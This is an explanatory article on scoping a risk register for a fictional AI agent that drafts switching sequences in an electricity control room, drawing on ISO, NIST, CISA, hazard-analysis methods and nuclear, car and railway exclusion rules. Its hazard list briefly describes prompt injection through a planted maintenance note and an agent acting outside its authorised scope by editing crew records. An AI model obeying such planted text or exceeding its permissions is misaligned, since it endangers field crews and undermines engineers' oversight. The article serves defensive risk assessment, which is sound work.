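# Which hazards belong in the risk register of a frontier AI deployment

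## What a risk register is and what scoping decides

A risk register is a document in which an organisation lists the risks it has identified. Each entry gives the risk's causes, its likely consequences, the measures already in place against it and the person responsible for it. Companies, public bodies and project teams keep registers in spreadsheets or specialised software, usually with one row per risk.

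The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) provides a risk register template with typical columns in *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025). Each row has an identifier, a priority, a category and a short description of what could happen, followed by estimates of likelihood and impact and an exposure rating that combines them. The remaining columns give the response's type, cost and description, the risk owner and the current status. Organisations can record the assumptions behind an entry separately, so that the register stays a summary. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) calls for the register itself to document the assessment's scope, assumptions and methods, along with the changes from one version to the next.

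The description column should contain a short causal account of the risk. In NIST's example, construction work severs a fibre-optic cable that nobody had protected with conduit, the data centre loses its connection, and the enterprise can no longer use its financial systems. This account includes the source of the trouble, an existing weakness, the thing affected and the damage, and an organisation could intervene at any of these points.

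### The vocabulary of risk

Most of the standard terms come from *Risk management* (2018), guideline 31000 of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO defines risk broadly, as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which includes gains as well as losses. Safety engineers use a narrower sense, the probability and severity of harm, and that is the useful sense for machinery that can injure people. A garden swimming pool can illustrate the other terms.

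| Term | Meaning | At the swimming pool |
|---|---|---|
| Risk source | Anything that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk | Two parents who each assume that the other is watching |
| Hazard | A potential source of harm | Deep water |
| Event | An occurrence, or a change in circumstances | A toddler falls in |
| Consequence | The outcome of an event | The toddler needs hospital treatment |
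| Control | A measure that maintains or modifies risk | A fence with a self-closing gate |
| Inherent risk | The risk before any control | The chance and severity of a drowning with no fence and nobody on watch |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains with the controls in place | The chance and severity of a drowning with the fence up, including on days when someone props the gate open |

Hazards are one kind of risk source. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, a hazard, such as high voltage, has a property, condition or state that can itself cause harm once something activates it. Other risk sources, such as poor data or unclear authority, can produce risk without being harmful in that way. The distinction is not always clear. A badly set permission in a computer system looks harmless, but it counts as a hazard here because it is a condition that can do damage as soon as someone uses it.

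An event can also be a risk source. A storm blowing down the pool fence is an event, and the gap it leaves is a source of further risk. ISO explicitly allows for this and adds that consequences can escalate through cascading effects. It also cautions that controls do not always work as intended, which is why the table includes the propped-open gate.

Inherent risk is partly theoretical, because few organisations begin with no protection. NIST therefore works mostly with "current risk", the risk that remains after any steps management has already taken.

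Strictly speaking, a register lists risks rather than hazards. A hazard is "in the register" if the causal story of at least one row starts with that hazard or passes through it.

### From scope to treatment

ISO describes an assessment that moves through scope and criteria, identification, analysis, evaluation and treatment. The severed cable shows what happens at each point.

Assessors first decide what the assessment covers. ISO lists "specific inclusions and exclusions" and the relationship to other projects among the things to settle at this stage. For the data centre, they have to decide whether the assessment stops at the wall of the building or includes the street outside. They also set their criteria: how much risk the organisation will accept, how they will measure likelihood and consequences, and how they will treat several risks that occur together or in sequence.

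Next, the assessors identify and describe risks, using techniques that range from guided brainstorming to a component-by-component search for failures. ISO advises organisations to identify risks whether or not they control the sources, so the assessors should not ignore the cable just because the road crew works for somebody else.

In the analysis, the assessors estimate likelihood and consequences and examine how well the existing controls work. In the UK government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026), guidance for public bodies that adopt AI, teams score likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. A likelihood of 2 means a probability between 5 and 20 per cent, and an impact of 5 means a catastrophe. If the firm gives the cable a likelihood of 2 and an impact of 4, the risk scores 8 out of 25.

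Evaluation compares that result with the criteria. If the firm has decided to act on anything above 6, the cable needs attention. If the cable had scored 4, the firm could have just kept its existing controls.

Treatment is the choice of what to do about a risk. An organisation can give up the activity, remove the source of the risk, change the likelihood or the consequences, share the risk through insurance or a contract, or knowingly keep it. Running a cable through conduit would make a cut less likely, and a second cable along another route would reduce the consequences. Since a treatment can introduce new risks, ISO makes monitoring and review part of treatment.

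If the firm had drawn the boundary at the wall, the street would be out of scope and nobody would write the cable down. The analysis step, as NIST describes it, estimates the likelihood of "each identified risk event", so the cable would get no estimate. The firm would have nothing to compare with its criteria and no row in which to propose conduit. A reader could question a low score, but a manager sorting the register by score would not notice that the cable was missing.

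NIST describes how organisations combine the registers of individual systems into an enterprise register, and then into a ranked profile that senior executives use to allocate money. A risk left out of a system's register therefore cannot reach that profile unless another team has recorded it in its own register, as the firm's telecommunications team may have done with the cable.

A gentler way to shorten a list is to sort the risks after identifying them. *The Owner's Role in Project Risk Management* (National Academies, 2005) describes a project director who separates the minor risks on a working list from those that need follow-up. The director would at least look briefly at the cable before setting it aside, whereas a boundary drawn in advance can remove a hazard before anyone has looked at it.

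ISO treats the process as iterative, so assessors can revisit the scope when they learn something new. It also calls for telling decision makers which exclusions influenced the analysis. Neither remedy helps much if the assessors never noticed that they were excluding anything.

### Why a deployment is more than its model

*Frontier AI* usually refers to the most advanced AI models of the day. Ziosi and colleagues define it as general-purpose systems that can perform a wide range of tasks. A program that only predicts when an electrical transformer will fail is narrow AI. A large language model, which learns from large amounts of text and other data, can summarise a maintenance report, write software and plan a repair. An AI agent is software that uses a model to make decisions and take actions, often through other programs called tools.

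The model cannot open a circuit breaker on its own. Whether it can contribute to opening one depends on the rest of the deployment, which includes the tools it has, the permissions on its account, the data it reads, the computers and networks it runs on, and the people who act on its output. If the same model drafts letters in one office and switching plans in another, the two deployments should have very different registers.

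Safety work has not given these parts equal attention. Ziosi and colleagues, who reviewed the literature stage by stage, find that many company safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and tends to do, and are less systematic about what a particular installation allows it to do. They also find no standard way to list the dependencies of a system assembled from several vendors' components, which leaves blind spots where the components connect. An individual operator may do better than these frameworks and standards, but one that adopts a developer's list of risks unchanged is likely to inherit the gaps.

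Deployments also change after the assessment. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* names model updates, new data inputs and shifts in use as possible sources of unforeseen risks, and advises teams to repeat the identification step throughout a system's life.

### An AI agent in a control room

The following deployment is fictional. A regional electricity network operator runs a control room day and night. When a fault trips a line, the control engineers have to find the fault, isolate it and restore supply by opening and closing switches in the right order. A mistake can black out more customers or put voltage on a line where a crew is working.

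The operator gives part of this job to an AI agent, which uses a frontier model running in a vendor's cloud. The agent reads alarms, network measurements, maintenance records and messages from field crews. It ranks the faults by urgency and prepares a sequence of switching commands for each. A human engineer approves or rejects every sequence before any switch moves. A separate program, the monitor, logs what the agent reads and does.

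The closest official guidance is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other agencies from the United States and six other countries. *Operational technology* means the systems that control physical equipment. According to CISA, language models typically run on business networks, while narrower predictive models are used closer to the machinery. CISA judges that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology. It advises operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a human is in the loop, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation.

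The fictional operator has followed the advice to keep a human in the loop, but it has put a language model much closer to the switches than CISA describes as usual. The approval step then matters a great deal, because the engineer who approves a sequence may be relying on the agent's account of the fault.

The comparable installation is the same control room with conventional software in place of the agent. The building, staff, network and approval rule are identical. This software follows fixed rules to sort the alarms and fill in switching templates.

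A hazard is *shared* if it is still there when the conventional software replaces the agent. The control room has at least five of these:

- Power loss: the mains supply fails and the backup generator does not start.
- Network outage: the control room loses its data links to the substations or to the outside world.
- Server-room fire: heat, smoke or the extinguishing system puts the computers out of action.
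- Stolen credentials: an intruder logs in with an engineer's password.
- Misconfigured permissions: an administrator lets an account issue commands when it should only read data.

A hazard is *AI-specific* if it exists only because of the AI system. The agent brings four:

- Following instructions hidden in data: someone plants a sentence in a maintenance note, and the agent treats it as an order. Security specialists call this prompt injection.
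- Acting outside its authorised scope: the agent uses a tool or a file within its reach to do something that nobody asked it to do.
- Confident wrong advice: the agent places the fault on the wrong line and explains its conclusion in fluent, plausible prose.
- Changed behaviour after a model update: the vendor replaces the model overnight, and the same alarms now lead to different switching sequences.

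CISA notes that traditional cybersecurity risks remain in AI systems, so access control, auditing and encryption still apply, and that prompt injection and similar attacks add to those risks. It lists both kinds of risk in a single entry of its risk table. The *AI Risk Management Toolkit* instead allows a team to answer many of its security questions with material from an existing cybersecurity assessment, provided that the team has expanded those answers to cover the use of AI.

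The operator in the example is in much the same position. Its facilities team already has a register that covers power loss and fire, and its IT department has another that covers stolen passwords and faulty permissions. Copying these into a third register would take time and might obscure the four hazards that nobody in the building has dealt with before. But the older registers describe a control room without an agent. Should the AI deployment's register also include the five shared hazards?

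## How assessors set the boundary of a deployment and find its hazards

The operator's assessors can't sensibly decide to drop a hazard they haven't found. Where they set the deployment's boundary and how they search inside it both change the list of hazards, so they have to settle both before deciding what to do with the five shared hazards.

### Where the deployment ends

According to Ziosi and colleagues, a boundary sets which assets, processes and activities the risk management covers. The boundary of an electrical transformer is fairly easy to set, because it has a casing, a manufacturer and one job. The agent's boundary is harder to set, because its model runs on the computers of a vendor that sells the same model to customers in many other industries. Suppose a software firm wrote the connector that fetches maintenance notes, and the operator's IT department built the approval screen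 and manages the accounts. The vendor and the software firm have their own suppliers too. The assessors have to decide how far to follow this chain of suppliers, and they can inspect only the part nearest to them.

Some standards start from roles. ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation, suggests that each organisation work out whether it is a provider, producer or customer of the AI system. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI blurs these roles, because some companies both build models and sell services that use them, and customers can fine-tune a model (train it further) on their own data. If the operator fine-tunes the agent on ten years of switching logs, it has done part of a producer's work and becomes responsible for any bad practices the agent learns from them.

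A list of a system's parts, such as the proposed "AI bill of materials", would help assessors find hazards they miss between components. But assessors also lack a standard way to record who is responsible for each interface, and Ziosi and colleagues warn that this weakens accountability.

Suppose the connector in the control room passes only the first 2,000 characters of each maintenance note to the agent. A crew writes a long note about a damaged pole and adds at the end that two people will stay on the line until noon. The records system stores the whole note, but the connector shortens it, as its manual describes. The agent finds no mention of a crew and proposes to restore power to the line. Each supplier could assess its own component carefully and find nothing wrong. The operator's list already includes confident wrong advice, but nobody had written down this way it could happen.

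The boundary also has to include people who never use the agent. Field crews write some of what it reads, and a bad switching sequence could kill them. Households with medical equipment could lose power for longer if the agent gives their fault too low a priority. For comparison, Ziosi and colleagues cite a standard from the engineers' association IEEE that lists those with a stake in self-driving cars, including pedestrians, taxi unions and parking enforcers.

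Uses are the hardest part of the boundary to define. The operator bought the agent to rank faults and draft switching sequences. In a storm, a tired engineer might also ask it which crew to send first, or let it write the handover for the next shift. Ziosi and colleagues argue that assessors should consider foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses, and find that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

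General-purpose models do not fit neatly into any single software category, so an operator that sets the boundary of a deployment by category may end up with a poor scope. If it classifies an agent as "decision support", for example, it can reuse the scope it normally applies to such software, but this saves time only if the category fits.

For the control room, a reasonable boundary would include anything that can change a switching command or an engineer's decision about one. The connector, the crews' notes, the vendor's update process, the power supply, the network and the password system would all be inside. Somebody would then have to consider the backup generator, but the assessors would not have to analyse it in full.

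### Three ways to search the control room

Assessors usually use a structured technique to find hazards inside the boundary, and each technique draws attention to different things. A competent team would probably get the results below in the fictional control room.

A **structured what-if session** (SWIFT) is guided brainstorming. *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) describes one at a London service for patients on blood-thinning medicine. The facilitators went through the clinic's work step by step and asked what would happen if a step went wrong, beginning with a missing patient list.

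The operator could bring together two control engineers, an IT administrator, a crew supervisor and someone from the vendor. They would follow a fault from the first alarm to the last switch, asking what would happen if the alarm arrived late, if the agent ranked a hospital's fault last, or if an engineer approved the sequence without reading it.

A list of prompts keeps the group from asking only about the hazards its members already worry about. *Analyse des risques et prévention des accidents majeurs* (Hourtolou, 2002) reproduces the ten prompts that one team used at an ammonia store. They include operating errors, equipment malfunction, external influences and "utility failures", which would cover a loss of electricity. A group with this list would therefore consider the power supply even if nobody had decided that shared hazards belong in the register. It would have no prompt for instructions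 hidden in a maintenance note, because chemical engineers had no reason to write one. The group would discuss the shortened note only if somebody knew how the connector worked or happened to ask what the agent does with an incomplete message.

**Failure mode and effects analysis**, or FMEA, begins with the parts or steps of a system. For each one, the team asks how it could fail and what would follow. In the usual version, which the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* describes, the team scores every failure for occurrence (O), severity (S) and detectability (D), where a high D means that the failure is hard to notice. The product of the three is the risk priority number:

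RPN = O × S × D

Failures that score above a chosen cut-off need action. Suppose the operator uses scales from 1 to 10 and a cut-off of 100. A backup generator failing to start might score 2 × 6 × 2 = 24. An agent placing the fault on the wrong line might score 5 × 9 × 7 = 315, so the team would address only the agent's error.

The generator's 2 deserves more trust than the agent's 5, because the 2 can come from years of test records and the 5 is close to a guess. The method is also designed to find parts that fail, so a team could easily miss the shortened note, since the connector works as specified. A team can miss a stolen password for the same reason, because the login system is working correctly when it admits an intruder with the right password.

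**Systems-theoretic process analysis**, or STPA, treats an accident as a failure of control. The team first names the losses it wants to prevent, such as the death of a crew member, and the dangerous states that could lead to them, such as a live line with people working on it. Then it diagrams each controller, what it controls, and the feedback it receives. In the control room, the engineer controls the switches, the agent influences the engineer, and the vendor controls which version of the model is running.

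The team now takes each control action and looks for circumstances in which it would be unsafe. Take the command to close the breaker on line 14:

- Giving the command is unsafe if a crew is on the line.
- Withholding it is unsafe if a hospital is running on its last hour of battery power.
- Giving it too early is unsafe if nobody has isolated the fault.

For actions that last for a while, the team also asks about stopping too soon or carrying on too long.

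The last step is to look for reasons someone might take an unsafe action. For example, an engineer might approve closing the breaker with a crew on the line because the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, which omits the crew. When the team asks why the summary omits the crew, it has a good chance of reaching the connector, because it is following information between components. The same questioning also leads to ordinary faults, such as a network outage that delays a command or an intruder who approves one with a stolen password.

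| Hazard or cause | What-if session | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power loss | Found through the prompt on utilities | Found as a failure of the supply or generator | Found as a reason why a command comes late or never |
| Server-room fire | Found through the prompt on external influences | Found as a cause of computer failure | Found for its effect on commands; danger to staff only if the team lists it as a loss |
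| Stolen credentials | Found if someone from IT raises it | Easy to miss, because the login works | Found as a way for an outsider to approve a command |
| Hidden instructions | Easy to miss without a special prompt | Found if the team knows that models can fail in this way | Found as a reason for an unsafe sequence |
| Model update | Found if someone asks about changes | Easy to miss, because no part has broken | Found as an action that the vendor controls |
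| Shortened maintenance note | Found if someone present knows the connector | Easy to miss, because every part meets its specification | Found by asking what the engineer and the agent could not see |

STPA does well in this table partly because the example suits it. A team that leaves the vendor off the diagram will probably not think about updates, and the method does not estimate likelihoods. The published evidence on AI systems is encouraging but limited. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to an existing sketch of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is safe enough to use. Mylius listed unsafe control actions and concluded that STPA can identify causes that unstructured analysis may miss. Unstructured analysis is fairly easy to improve on, so this does not establish that STPA would find more than a well-run what-if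 session. Mylius recommends STPA as a complement to the capability thresholds and model evaluations that AI companies already use, or as a check on their coverage.

*From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA into a guideline called PHASE, which accounts for AI systems' opacity, uncertain capabilities and complex outputs, and covers development as well as operation. Covering development would matter if the operator fine-tuned the agent, because an error in the training logs could go unnoticed until the first bad storm.

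### Methods and catalogues made for AI

The older techniques were developed for machinery with clear limits and predictable behaviour. Ziosi and colleagues say that they are harder to apply to general-purpose AI, because it can do so many things and because interactions between its parts can have effects out of proportion to the original fault.

In 2025 Wisakanto and colleagues adapted probabilistic risk assessment for AI. Engineers use the method to trace the chains of events that lead to accidents and estimate their likelihood. In the adapted version, assessors examine aspects of the AI system, such as its capabilities, its knowledge of a field and its affordances (what its surroundings allow it to do), and work out how these could lead to harm. Suppose the control-room agent knows a great deal about substations and its account can edit maintenance files. A team that considered these two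 facts together might realise that the agent could "correct" a record that a crew relies on. The agent would then be acting outside its authorised scope, and a search that examined each component separately might miss this hazard.

In 2025, Campos and colleagues proposed a broader framework that covers all of risk management and also borrows from nuclear power and aviation. In 2023, Koessler and Schuett recommended the fishbone diagram, an older tool in which a team starts from an unwanted event and sorts its possible causes along branches. They considered it useful for very uncertain risks but a poor fit for non-linear ones, such as competition between AI companies.

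Catalogues are quicker to use. The AI Risk Repository of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) gathers AI risks into a common structure, and MITRE ATLAS lists tactics for attacking AI systems. The what-if group could have found its missing question about hidden instructions in a catalogue of attacks. Catalogues also give people from different organisations a shared vocabulary, which helps when the vendor and the control engineers use different words for the same problem.

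A team that ticks off every entry in a catalogue of hazards may wrongly think it has finished. Koessler and Schuett recommend catalogues, but warn that one based on little empirical data can look more complete than it is. A general catalogue won't show that this operator's connector cuts notes off at 2,000 characters, and a list of AI risks is unlikely to include the backup generator.

Ziosi and colleagues explain that many databases of past AI incidents depend on voluntary reports, so they may contain the events that attracted the most attention instead of the most likely or the worst. An operator should read these databases for ideas but should not treat an absence of control-room incidents as evidence that control rooms are safe.

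### Several teams at the same site

If the choice of technique and boundary matters this much, competent teams assessing the same site should produce different hazard lists. European researchers tested this at chemical plants. *ASSURANCE* (Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou, 2000) describes an exercise from around 1990 in which 11 teams carried out risk analyses. Their results differed greatly, but the organisers could not examine why in enough detail.

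Their successors therefore compared the work stage by stage. In the ASSURANCE project, which ran from 1998 to 2001, seven teams, including a government regulator, a university and several research institutes, studied the ammonia store from which the ten what-if prompts came. The store had a refrigerated 15,000-tonne tank of liquid ammonia, ten pressurised 100-tonne tanks, and pipelines and loading points for ships and lorries. All the teams had the same documents, the same site visit and the same answers to their questions, but they looked for hazards in different ways. One used SWIFT, for example, another worked backwards from a leak to its causes, and two relied on checklists.

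*Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* (Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues, 2002) reports that the teams' scenarios differed substantially in detail, but that every team found the most important events. Hourtolou compares the scenarios that the teams kept for further study at the refrigerated tank and the ship terminal. Only two of the 17 clearly appear on all seven lists, and both are ruptures of large pipes. Still, the teams easily agreed on 11 reference scenarios for the whole site.

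Most of the disagreement about which scenarios to keep came from the teams' rules for shortening their lists, according to Hourtolou. One team dropped accidents with effects that would stay inside the site, another dropped leaks of less than 4 kilograms per second, and a third ranked its scenarios without excluding any. The teams also used different words for the same frequency, so an event that would happen between once in 100,000 years and once in 10 million years was "probable" to one team and "very improbable" to another.

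The teams' frequency estimates varied more than their lists did. For an arm breaking or disconnecting while a lorry was unloading, the highest estimate was about 14,000 times the lowest. One team accounted for most of that gap. The other five estimates were within a factor of 40, which is still a wide range for deciding whether to spend money on a better arm.

The agreement on major events is encouraging for anyone who writes a register, but Lauridsen and colleagues caution that it does not extend to accident prevention, because the techniques differ widely in their ability to identify hazards and preventive measures. Two teams can both list a broken loading arm while one has considered excess pressure and the other has considered the arm moving too far, and these causes need different controls. The project also left out a detailed analysis of human and managerial factors, which the control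 room's approval step depends on. Teams that assess AI agents will probably agree less than these teams did, because they have much less to draw on than decades of experience with chemical accidents.

At the London clinic, Potts and colleagues had one group of five people identify risks in a what-if session and another group of five use a healthcare version of FMEA. The groups had matching professional backgrounds, the same facilitators and the same diagram of the clinic's work. The what-if group found 61 risks and the FMEA group found 72. Only 17 of the 61 what-if risks had a full match on the FMEA list, and 33 had no match at all. Twelve risks on the FMEA list received the top rating and went forward for further analysis. None of these had a full match on the what-if list, and seven had no match at all, including an incorrect update of the computer system.

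Besides using different techniques, the groups contained different people, and the what-if session lasted two hours while the FMEA took six, including lunch. In an earlier trial that Potts and colleagues cite, two groups also identified few risks in common, even though both applied FMEA to the same process and drew similar maps of it.

The overlap between two lists also gives a rough estimate of how many risks are on neither. Biologists count fish in the same way. They mark a first catch, release it and see how many marked fish turn up in a second. At the clinic, the FMEA group had found about 37 per cent of the what-if group's risks, with partial matches counted as half. If it had found the same share of all risks, its 72 would imply a total of about 195. Potts and colleagues use a more exact formula and get 190, so more than a third of the risks were probably on neither list. This assumes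 that the groups searched independently and that every risk was about equally easy to find. If both groups tended to miss the same risks, the true total would be higher.

Both workshops overlooked the same hazards, largely because of where the boundary was drawn. The diagram covered only work that the service controlled directly. Earlier investigations had strongly suggested that the most serious risks arose when patients moved between organisations, but communication with family doctors barely came up in either workshop. Participants also missed ordinary hazards. Nobody mentioned hygiene or needle safety, although the clinic took blood samples, and there was little discussion of general health and safety issues such as the suitability of the rooms. Needles did not appear among the steps on the diagram, though no one had decided to exclude them.

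Potts and colleagues recommend combining several techniques with evidence from past incidents. This is uncommon, at least in radiation therapy, where 49 of the 62 studies in the *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* used only one technique. A second technique takes staff time, and nine of the ten people in the clinic's workshops already thought the process needed more time. For the control room, a fair compromise might be a what-if session with a few added questions about AI, followed by STPA for the switching commands alone.

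The operator can check its hazard list with fairly little effort. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) tested FMEA work on two antibiotics by observing the real process, showing the findings to other healthcare professionals and comparing them with the hospital's incident reports. The operator could likewise sit in on a night shift, show its list to engineers who had not helped to write it, and read the control room's own fault log.

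Potts and colleagues also suggest treating the boundary as fuzzy. When somebody raises a problem that seems out of scope, the team writes it down anyway and returns to it regularly to see whether the scope should change. If a crew supervisor complains in the first meeting that nobody reads to the end of a long note, the team should add that to the list, even if the meeting is supposed to be about the AI.

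## Excluding hazards common to any comparable installation

The five shared hazards are now on the assessors' list. Other departments already deal with most of them, so the assessors may be tempted to make an *exclusion*, a decision not to analyse a hazard in this register. Nuclear safety has had written rules for exclusions since the early 1990s.

### Ordinary hazards at nuclear sites

The US Department of Energy is responsible for laboratories, waste stores and processing plants that handle radioactive material but are not reactors. The contractor that runs such a site must write a safety analysis, and most contractors use the method in the Department's *Preparation of Nonreactor Nuclear Facility Documented Safety Analysis* (2014), or DOE-STD-3009. The Department's August order, *Facility Safety* (2026), still requires that method for specified new facilities.

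These sites also have hot pipes, live wires and objects that can fall on people. The Department calls them "standard industrial hazards", meaning those common in general industry and construction. Assessors still have to identify them, but the safety analysis normally goes no further, because a separate federal worker safety regulation requires contractors to assess and control them.

An ordinary hazard comes back into the analysis in any of these circumstances:

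- It can start an accident.
- It can contribute to a significant uncontrolled release of radioactive or other hazardous material.
- It is a unique hazard to workers, such as explosive energy.

Assessors must also give the basis for every exclusion.

The Department's example is 115-volt wiring, which is ordinary building wiring in the United States. A worker who touches a bare wire may die, but worker-safety rules cover electrocution, so the safety analysis does not. If the same wire could start a fire that releases radioactive material, the assessors have to analyse that hazard. They therefore exclude one way the wire can do harm, and the wire itself may still appear elsewhere in the analysis.

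The U.S. Department of Energy's *Methodology* (1994), an earlier edition of the method, has a similar example with 440-volt cable inside a glovebox, a sealed cabinet in which workers handle dangerous material through built-in gloves. It also gives the reason for the rule, which is that assessors should not spend effort on hazards for which national codes already define good practice "without the need for special analysis". The U.S. Department of Energy's *DOE-STD-3009-2014 Requirements Table* (2015) compares the two editions and marks no significant change in this part, so the rule has been fairly stable.

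Being common is not enough to exclude a hazard from the risk register. *Screening Of Multiple Hazard Types*, a page from a handbook on hazard analysis, describes standard industrial hazards as well understood, with adequate safety guidance. Quantity also matters. Assessors can leave out household products such as bleach if the site has them in the form, quantity and concentration that the public can buy, but they could not leave out a tanker of bleach on those grounds.

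The Department also includes some otherwise excluded hazards because of whom they affect. For example, a large amount of compressed gas could suffocate the people who have to keep the facility safe. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs) for DOE-STD-3009-2014* (2026) likewise keeps chemical events in the analysis if they could affect a worker whose action the site relies on for safety. In the control room, the engineer who approves switching sequences is such a worker.

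This may seem to conflict with the U.S. Department of Energy's own nuclear safety regulation, which requires a safety analysis to address all hazards, radiological or not. Assessors can probably address an ordinary hazard by listing it and explaining why they went no further, but they could not leave it off the list.

### Fires in cars

ISO's *Road vehicles* (2018), its 26262 series on the safety of vehicle electronics, similarly excludes electric shock, fire, smoke, heat and related hazards unless malfunctioning safety-related electronics directly cause them. A seat fire is in scope if a faulty safety-related controller overheats and starts it, but not if a passenger drops a cigarette.

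The nuclear site exception covers ordinary hazards that can cause the special accident, such as a wiring fire that leads to a release, whereas the car exception covers ordinary hazards that the special system causes.

In the control room, a network outage could leave the agent with old measurements, so that it places a fault on the wrong line. The agent could also propose a sequence that switches off the line supplying the control room. A rule based only on the main nuclear exception could miss the power loss, and one based only on ISO's exception could miss the network outage.

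The contrast is less clear in practice. In an appendix, the U.S. Department of Energy also brings back into scope ordinary hazards that result from chemical or radiological ones, such as a tank explosion after radiolysis, in which radiation breaks molecules apart and can produce explosive gas. Car makers have to consider brake failures caused by electronic malfunctions. If they trace such a failure back to its causes, they may reach a fire started by a cigarette that burned through a cable, even though ISO's exception does not bring that fire back into scope.

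An AI operator should be careful with ISO's word "malfunctioning", because a system can cause harm while working as designed. ISO also excludes the nominal performance of electronics, which is roughly how well they do their job when nothing has failed. The connector that cuts maintenance notes off at 2,000 characters is working as its manual describes, and an agent that gives confident wrong advice may be running as its vendor built it. If the operator readmitted ordinary hazards only when something malfunctioned, it could miss a power cut that began with the shortened notes or the wrong advice.

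### Small risks and proven systems on the railways

European railways use a different test, which depends on the level of risk but is easy to confuse with a rule about common hazards. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) requires a company that makes a significant change to the railway to identify all reasonably foreseeable hazards and enter them in a hazard record. The company need not analyse a hazard further if the risk is "broadly acceptable", but it has to justify that judgement so that an independent assessor can check it.

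A risk is broadly acceptable when it is so small that another safety measure would be unreasonable. Whether other railways have the same hazard is irrelevant. For example, cars get stuck on level crossings in many countries, but the risk is still large enough to need attention.

The Commission also requires all the broadly acceptable risks together to stay below a defined proportion of the overall risk, although the regulation does not specify that proportion. Suppose the control-room operator chose 5 per cent and wanted to set aside 30 minor hazards, each contributing 0.3 per cent. Together they would make up 9 per cent, so the assessors would have to analyse some of them.

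A separate provision, on *reference systems*, is much closer to the idea of a comparable installation. If a similar system has already proved acceptably safe in use, the company can accept the risks that this system covers. The reference system must meet these conditions:

- It would still qualify for approval today.
- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- It works under similar operational and environmental conditions.

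Assessors then only need to check that the comparison is relevant and find where the new system differs from the old one. Where it differs, they have to show that it is at least as safe, or add safety measures.

The control room's conventional software would make a good reference system for some purposes, because it has worked in the same building through the same storms. But it does not read free text, depend on a vendor's cloud or change its behaviour when the vendor updates a model. The assessors could reasonably use the comparison to exclude hazards involving the building's fire doors, but not hazards that these differences affect.

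| Rule | What assessors can leave unanalysed | When they have to analyse it after all |
|---|---|---|
| US nuclear sites | Ordinary workplace hazards that worker-safety rules cover | The hazard can start an accident or add to a significant release, results from a chemical or radiological hazard, or is unique |
| Car electronics | Fire, electric shock and similar hazards | Malfunctioning safety-related electronics directly cause the hazard |
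| European railways, small risks | Risks too small to justify another safety measure | The small risks together exceed a set share of the total |
| European railways, reference systems | Risks that a similar, proven system covers | The new system deviates from the proven one |

The AI guidance is less explicit. CISA keeps ordinary cybersecurity risks alongside the new ones, and the *AI Risk Management Toolkit* lets teams reuse older assessments, but neither approach establishes that assessors can omit a hazard because any comparable installation has it.

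In AI work the exclusion seems to be mostly implicit. An assessor who starts from one of the model-centred company frameworks that Ziosi and colleagues describe may never consider the backup generator, and so never have to justify leaving it out.

### The argument for exclusion

The operator can still make a respectable argument for leaving a shared hazard out of the AI register. It needs four premises:

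1. The hazard is as large without the AI as with it.
2. Other rules and other people already control it.
3. Their controls work as well after the AI arrives.
4. The hazard neither causes an AI-specific accident nor results from one.

If all four are true, the operator would learn nothing about the AI by analysing the hazard again. Two rows about the same generator can also become inconsistent when the facilities team changes its testing schedule, and executives who combine the registers might count one risk twice. Repeating the analysis would also take some of the assessors' limited time away from the hazards that only the agent introduces, which they know least about.

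Before excluding a hazard, the operator has to check separately whether it would be just as large without the AI, whether someone is in charge of it, and whether its existing control, however good, will still work once the agent is deployed. People who say "any control room has that" are usually appealing only to the first condition, which doesn't establish the other two.

### Is the hazard as large without the AI?

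The server-room fire can be excluded. The agent runs in the vendor's cloud, so it adds no heat to the room, and a fire would have disabled the conventional software too. The likelihood of losing power is also unchanged, because the building has the same mains supply and generator.

A network outage can disrupt the agent more than the conventional software it replaced. Suppose the old software ran on the operator's own computers and needed only the links to the substations. The agent also needs a link to its vendor, and if that link fails, the engineers lose help that the old software would still have given them. The assessors should split this hazard in two, because the links to the substations are no more likely to fail than before, but the dependence on the vendor's link is new.

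If an administrator mistakenly lets the conventional software edit maintenance files, probably nothing happens, because no rule in the program tells it to edit them. An agent with the same permission might edit them. Administrators make the same number of these mistakes with either system, but each one can do more harm with an agent.

An opponent of exclusion could say this is true of power loss as well. After two years with the agent, the engineers may rarely write a switching sequence by hand, so a power cut that disables the agent would delay repairs longer than one that disabled the old software.

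This is a fair point, but the operator can address it without analysing the generator again. The engineers' lack of practice matters whenever the agent is unavailable, whether because of a power cut, a fire or a billing problem with the vendor. One row for "agent unavailable" can cover all of these, with regular practice by hand as a control. The register can exclude the generator only if it includes that row, and the facilities team can continue to look after the generator.

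A hazard that is just as large without the AI may still be far too large. If the generator fails half its tests, the control room has a serious problem with or without an agent. The railway rule guards against this by accepting only a reference system that would still qualify for approval.

### Do other people already control it?

At nuclear sites, the exclusion is based on a federal regulation. The control room can rely only on the facilities and IT registers, and neither covers a network outage. Facilities may consider the network IT's responsibility, while IT may consider the cables part of the building. If the assessors exclude all five shared hazards because "other departments have them", the outage will not be in any register.

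An entry in a risk register is weak evidence that a hazard is under control. The generator could be listed with an owner and a low risk score even though its starter battery is flat. A critic might conclude that the AI assessors should examine the generator themselves.

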